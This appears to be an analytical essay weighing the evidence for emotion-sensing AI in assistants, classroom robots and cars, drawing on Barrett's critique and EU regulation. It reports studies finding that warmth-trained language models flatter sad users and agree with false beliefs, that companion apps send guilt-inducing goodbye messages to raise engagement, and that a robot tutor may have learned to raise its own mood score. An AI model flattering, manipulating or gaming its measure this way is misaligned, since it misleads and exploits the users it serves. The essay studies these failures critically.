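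In Northeastern Global News' *‘Emotion detection’ AI is a $20 billion industry*, Barrett says people show the expected facial expression for an emotion about 20 to 30% of the time. If so, a program that relied on that expression would miss the emotion in most cases, however good its camera.

Barrett and her colleagues also found that professional actors, who might be expected to produce the standard faces, portrayed the same emotion with a variety of faces, according to Northeastern Global News' *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*. They found, too, that similar faces did not reliably go with the same emotion. Her favourite example of this is a close-up of Serena Williams at the 2008 US Open. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett shows the face before revealing that Williams has just beaten her sister Venus. The expression looks quite different once the viewer knows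 it shows triumph.

Better machine learning has not ended the dispute. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026), an article about Barrett's work, notes that detecting a smile isn't the same as detecting amusement. It reports that in 2005 a program rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. There is nothing to check these precise figures against. By contrast, a Canon subsidiary in Beijing fitted its office doors in 2020 with a system that opened them when someone smiled. It only had to detect a smile, so it could work perfectly even though some people presumably smiled just to get in.

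El Kaliouby had accepted much of this objection before Barrett made it. She wrote in her dissertation that a single display is only weak evidence of a complex mental state, so her program combined several over time. The actors on the DVD were free to express each state as they liked, and she discusses at length how much they varied. She also expected context to make such systems more accurate, as it does for people, and in Austin she listed it among the things that today's AI neglects. She and Barrett do disagree about the basic emotions. El Kaliouby wrote in 2005 that these, unlike complex states, have distinct facial expressions, which is the common view that Barrett disputes.

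Others think the face is more informative than Barrett allows. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* examined whether faces reveal only how pleasant a feeling is and how strongly it activates the person, with software guessing the emotion from those two things. It found that facial patterns predicted people's emotional states better than pleasantness and activation alone would explain, so the face seems to carry some information about the particular emotion.

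That finding is compatible with most of Barrett's review. Even Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who defend a revised theory of basic emotions, write that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of facial movements and an emotion. Both sides accept that faces carry some information but disagree about how much and why. *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts*, in which 12 research groups modeled the same recordings of bodily signals, also raises the possibility that researchers reach different conclusions about emotion simply because they set up their models differently.

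### What a scowl is worth

A signal can be informative and still unreliable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone is angry 10% of the time and scowls in 30% of their angry moments, the top of Barrett's range, and in 5% of all other moments. Suppose they also raise their voice at the same rates, and that the two signals are independent of each other both when the person is angry and when they are not.

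In 1,000 moments there are then 100 angry ones and 900 others:

| What the system waits for | Angry moments (of 100) | Other moments (of 900) | Chance that the person is angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scowl | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| A scowl and a raised voice | 9 | about 2 | 80% |
| Either of the two | 51 | about 88 | 37% |

A scowl raises the probability that a person is angry from 10% to 40%. A system that labelled every scowl as anger would still be wrong about 60% of them, because the person is not angry most of the time. The rarer the emotion, the more often the system would be wrong. If the person were angry only 1% of the time, a scowl would mean anger in about 6% of cases.

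Adding the voice helps a lot, and this is the best argument for el Kaliouby's multimodal sensing. When the face and voice both signal anger, the system is right 80% of the time. But both signals appear in only 9 of the 100 angry moments, so a system that requires both misses the other 91. A system that reacts to either signal catches about half of the angry moments, but nearly two in three of its detections are wrong.

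In practice, the second signal would probably add less than this, because the two are unlikely to be independent. Someone shouting to a friend across a noisy street may well screw up their face too, so the noise makes both signals wrongly suggest anger. A more useful second signal would be one that goes wrong for different reasons, such as what the person has just said. If they scowl while typing "this is the third time you've lost my booking", their voice would add little further evidence of anger.

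## What emotional sensing adds to assistants, robots and cars

Premise 5 is that machines serve people better if they sense feelings and adapt to them. Developers have built enough emotion-aware machines to check this. El Kaliouby's favourite uses are assistants, robots and cars, and the evidence differs considerably among them.

### Assistants that notice annoyance

While rehearsing a speech, el Kaliouby mentioned Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. It announced that it was playing Selena Gomez, and she had to yell at it several times before it responded. In her article for MIT Technology Review, she complains that it didn't detect her annoyance. She tells a similar story about Clippy, the animated helper in Microsoft's software. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Wouldn't You Like Alexa Better*, Clippy would pop up when she had a deadline for a paper and tell her she seemed to be writing a letter.

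Both stories began with a mistake that had nothing to do with emotion. Alexa mistook a mention of its name for a command, and Clippy misjudged the document. A more accurate assistant would not have annoyed el Kaliouby at all. Sensing emotion could help afterwards, by signalling that something had gone wrong. El Kaliouby wants assistants to notice when a wrong answer has annoyed the user, and to apologise. That would be useful when a user doesn't complain aloud, but she was shouting "Alexa, stop!", and a device that recognised those words would not have needed to sense her emotion.

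She also imagines more ambitious uses. She told VentureBeat that her favourite example is the film *Her*, in which an AI assistant knows a man so well that it can persuade him to give up his negative outlook on life. She called this "the true power of these conversational interfaces". In her TED talk, excerpted in NPR's *Will our screens soon be able read our emotions* (2015), she said she would like a fridge that detects when its owner is stressed and locks itself to prevent binge eating.

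Someone who buys that fridge has chosen the goal, and the fridge helps them stick to it. But knowing when a person's willpower is low is just as useful for selling them snacks as for withholding them. Some companion apps already use persuasion for the company's benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six major apps, five of which answered users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as ones that made them feel guilty for leaving. These tactics significantly increased engagement. In *Her*, the man falls in love with his assistant, so the film illustrates dependence at least as well as self-improvement.

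### Warmth, flattery and dependence

An assistant that adapts to people's feelings will presumably be kind to those who are sad. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured the harm such kindness can do. In their Oxford experiment, first reported in 2025, they took 3,667 answers from real ChatGPT conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing the content. They trained five language models on the rewritten answers, then compared each model with its original version on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

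The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The paper's abstract gives the increase after warmth training as 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average on plain questions was 7.4. It rose or fell with what the user added to the question:

| What the user adds | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
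| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, but the warm one sympathizes and agrees. Training on the same conversations in a cold style didn't cause this problem, so the warmth seems to be responsible. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

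The models dated from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that companies may train theirs in more sophisticated ways. They add that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare. The result for sadness is still awkward for el Kaliouby's argument. The models had no cameras and picked up the user's mood from a sentence in the message, and they misled users most when that sentence expressed sadness. With a better sensor, such a model would detect sadness in more users and so mislead more of them. The researchers suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, though nobody yet knows whether that would keep them both warm and honest.

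A friendly tone is probably not at fault in itself. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They found that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot came away about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to make amends.

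In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone and content separately. A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on either outcome, while agreement had a large effect. Warmth therefore seems fairly harmless as long as the substance stays the same. The Oxford experiment suggests that training for warmth often changes the substance too, even when developers try to change only the style.

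Flattery may also affect how people see their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Those with a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. The difference was small, and the flattering chatbot's users didn't spend less time with other people. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. When 500 other participants tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best.

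El Kaliouby has argued that people will trust machines only if the machines understand them. On this evidence, feeling understood is enough, and a machine can produce that feeling simply by agreeing with people. The EQ benchmarks she wants would therefore reward flattery if they asked users how well the AI understood them.

The evidence on emotional dependence is less clear. According to *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), some users of AI companions became dependent on them after confiding in them and receiving support. One user was sad to be venting to an AI about personal difficulties and felt there was nobody else. We can't tell from such remarks whether the companion caused the isolation or whether the user turned to it because they were already isolated.

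Randomised trials can do so better, and two of them are less alarming. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, in which people's assigned condition made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent, but they may already have been lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a 21-day trial with 183 people, some of whom chatted daily with an AI companion while others played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. A few weeks may be too short for a deep attachment to form.

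El Kaliouby's view has become more cautious since she praised *Her*. In Austin, according to Masters of Scale, she said that AI could support someone who lies awake at two in the morning with a problem, but that it should not replace a human. She wants human oversight and thinks that today's models have very few guardrails. She mentioned young people who had harmed themselves after using chatbots, and called for developers to test every new model against safety guidelines. She was less sure about AI friends, which are patient and always available, but she said their appeal "does say something about us as humans".

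With these conditions, premise 5 is much more plausible for assistants, but it becomes a different claim. Sensing and adapting to a user's feelings helps if the assistant stays truthful and works towards goals the user would endorse, and better sensing doesn't make it do either.

### A robot in the classroom

In her 2016 post, el Kaliouby cited Tega, a robot from MIT's Media Lab, as an example of emotion-aware AI already in use. Tega was designed as a learning companion for young children and used Affectiva's software to read their facial expressions.

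For *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (2016), Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues put the robot Tega in three preschool classrooms at a school near Boston for two months. The children, aged three to five, played a tablet game in which they helped a cartoon toucan travel to Spain. The toucan taught them Spanish words, while Tega played as their teammate and encouraged them. A phone next to the robot used the child's face to estimate valence, or how positive the child's feelings were, from −100 to 100, and engagement, from 0 to 100.

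The robot's program sorted valence into three levels and engagement into two. It also took account of whether the child was busy with the game and whether the last answer was right, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible situations. After each task it chose one of seven responses, including an excited "Woo hoo, you're trying so hard!", a yawn and doing nothing. At first it largely mirrored the child's mood. For one group of children, it then learned by trial and error which responses earned the highest score on this formula:

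Score = 0.4 × (valence + 100) / 2 + 0.6 × engagement

For example, a child with a valence of 20 and an engagement of 70 would earn the robot 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 66 points. The robot kept its original rules for the other group.

The personalised robot had a clear effect on mood. Between the first and last sessions, valence rose among the children who played with it and fell among the others. The children also learned new Spanish words during the study, but in their summary Gordon and colleagues credit personalisation with improving mood, not with increasing the number of words learned.

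Even the mood result calls for caution, for three reasons. First, the study was small. Only 27 of the 34 children completed the minimum of three sessions, and nine of those 27 were still learning English and didn't follow the robot's spoken directions. Second, the researchers measured mood with the same software whose readings the robot was trying to raise, so the robot may have made the children happier, or it may have learned what makes a child smile for a moment. Third, both versions of the robot read the children's faces. One learned from those readings and the other responded to them by fixed rules, so the experiment can't show that an emotion-aware robot is better than an emotion-blind one.

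A later trial by some of the same researchers had better learning results. In *A Model-Free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach*, Park, Grover and colleagues (2019) tested a storytelling robot in schools for three months with 67 children aged four to six, who were either bilingual or learning English. Some children had a robot that chose stories to suit each of them, some had one with a fixed curriculum, and the rest had no robot. The first group learned and remembered more of the target words than the other two and used more of the target sentence structures. This fits el Kaliouby's argument, but the robot chose stories to suit each child's progress in the language as well as their engagement, so the trial doesn't show how much the emotional cues added.

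El Kaliouby told an audience in Austin that the latest humanoid robots can unload a dishwasher and fold laundry, but that she wouldn't want one at home because they are "big and scary" and don't really know how to interact with people. She blames design teams who think only about what the robot can do. Part of this complaint has little to do with sensing emotion. Tega's designers made it small and furry so that children would like it, and that would have worked without a camera. She doesn't have the same worries about robots that do dangerous work away from people, and her firm was considering investing in a company that builds humanoid robots to weld ships.

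### Cars that watch the driver

In her 2020 article on AI's lack of emotional intelligence, el Kaliouby describes a car system that warns drivers when they start to doze off or lose concentration. The same car might detect that its owner is stressed after work and play soothing music or suggest a takeaway. In an April 2020 essay, she goes further and imagines cars that take over the wheel when the driver is too angry, distracted or tired, "preventing millions of accidents each year".

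She also makes a good point about cars that drive themselves only some of the time, reported in De La Cruz's *How Affectiva's Rana el Kaliouby Is Engineering Emotional Intelligence* (2017). Such a car must hand control back to a person, and it first needs to detect whether that person is awake and paying attention or watching a film.

Driver monitoring has become common. Affectiva launched its system for cars in 2018, and Smart Eye, which bought Affectiva, came to the same market from eye tracking. The EU's General Safety Regulation has required a drowsiness warning in every new car since July 2024 and a distraction warning since July 2026. Manufacturers can infer drowsiness without a camera, from the way someone steers, but the distraction warning depends on where the driver is looking.

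The safety benefit makes sense in theory but is harder to establish. The European Commission expects the regulation to save more than 25,000 lives by 2038, but that forecast covers a package of measures, including automatic emergency braking. A warning also helps only if the driver responds to it. Tired drivers may carry on because they are nearly home, and drivers who get too many false alarms learn to ignore the warnings.

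Even if driver monitoring saves many lives, that would be little evidence that cars can recognise emotion. Drooping eyelids and a gaze on a phone are much easier to verify than anger. Researchers can check a gaze tracker by asking people to look at a known point, and they can test a drowsiness detector on volunteers kept awake all night. They have no equally good way of checking whether a driver who scowls is angry or just squinting into the sun. El Kaliouby includes drowsiness and distraction among the "emotional states" that a car should recognise, so by her definition a success in driver monitoring is a success for emotion AI. The preamble to the EU's AI Act defines emotion more narrowly, excluding physical states such as fatigue, and gives the detection of tired drivers as an example of what it excludes.

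Detecting real emotions might still help, since an angry driver is plausibly more dangerous. But the system must be more accurate when its mistakes could do more harm. Playing soothing music to a calm driver does no harm, but taking control of the car because the system mistook concentration for rage could cause an accident.

### Consent, work and school

For as long as she has been selling emotion AI, el Kaliouby has said that people must know it's running, agree to it beforehand and be able to opt out at any time. AI Business' *Affectiva To Make Technology Emotionally Intelligent* (2016) quotes her as saying that Affectiva never recorded faces without an explicit opt-in. In later articles, she rules out security and surveillance uses because the people being watched can't refuse.

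Driver monitoring doesn't fit these conditions very well, because buyers can't opt in to a system that the law requires in every new car. The EU instead protects drivers by restricting what happens to their data. The systems must work in a closed loop, keep only the data they need for the warning and not pass it on to third parties. These limits may protect people better than a consent form they don't read.

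Consent to emotion analysis is weakest where one side has power over the other. In the April 2020 essay, el Kaliouby recommended learning systems that detect how engaged a student is. She also recommended emotion analysis as a way for recruiters to match people to jobs and "eliminate much of the unconscious bias that occurs in hiring". *Why Teaching Computers Emotional Intelligence Is Important* (Kopytoff, 2018) describes the theory behind one use in hiring, that better candidates for jobs with customers show a wider range of emotions. An applicant who needs the job can hardly refuse to be analysed. The analysis could also replace the old bias with a new one against applicants who are shy or come from cultures where people show less emotion.

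The EU has banned both uses. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless they serve medical or safety purposes. The Commission's guidelines also apply the ban to recruitment. A Tega in a European preschool would probably be illegal, since it infers children's feelings from their faces.

The Act's preamble gives the imbalance of power as one reason for the ban. It also cites the limited reliability of such systems, their lack of specificity and the difficulty of generalising from them, which are very close to the three objections in Barrett's review. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, the channels that el Kaliouby considers most important. A tutoring program may therefore still respond to a pupil who types "I don't get this".

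### Her forecasts

In her May 2015 TED talk, el Kaliouby predicted that within five years all our devices would have an "emotion chip" and that we would no longer remember being unable to frown at a device to show dislike. In June 2017, De La Cruz reports, she made the same forecast, this time for "three to five years" ahead. That October, she wrote that she expected the technologies around us to become emotion-aware within five years and to read our emotional states "just the way humans do".

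The first forecast fell due in 2020 and the others by 2022, and all failed. Phones and fridges did not get emotion chips. El Kaliouby said in 2026 that technology is completely oblivious to nonverbal signals, so the forecasts failed by her own account, although she overstated the case. Cars that monitor a driver's gaze are a partial success, as are general-purpose models that accept images and speech.

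She did better at predicting what people would want from machines. In 2016 she told an interviewer that people were already confiding in a chatbot built into cars, even about abusive relationships, and that developers had "better respond to it". Ten years later, according to figures cited in a study of flattery by Ibrahim and colleagues, 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults were turning to chatbots for personal support, most of them presumably by typing.
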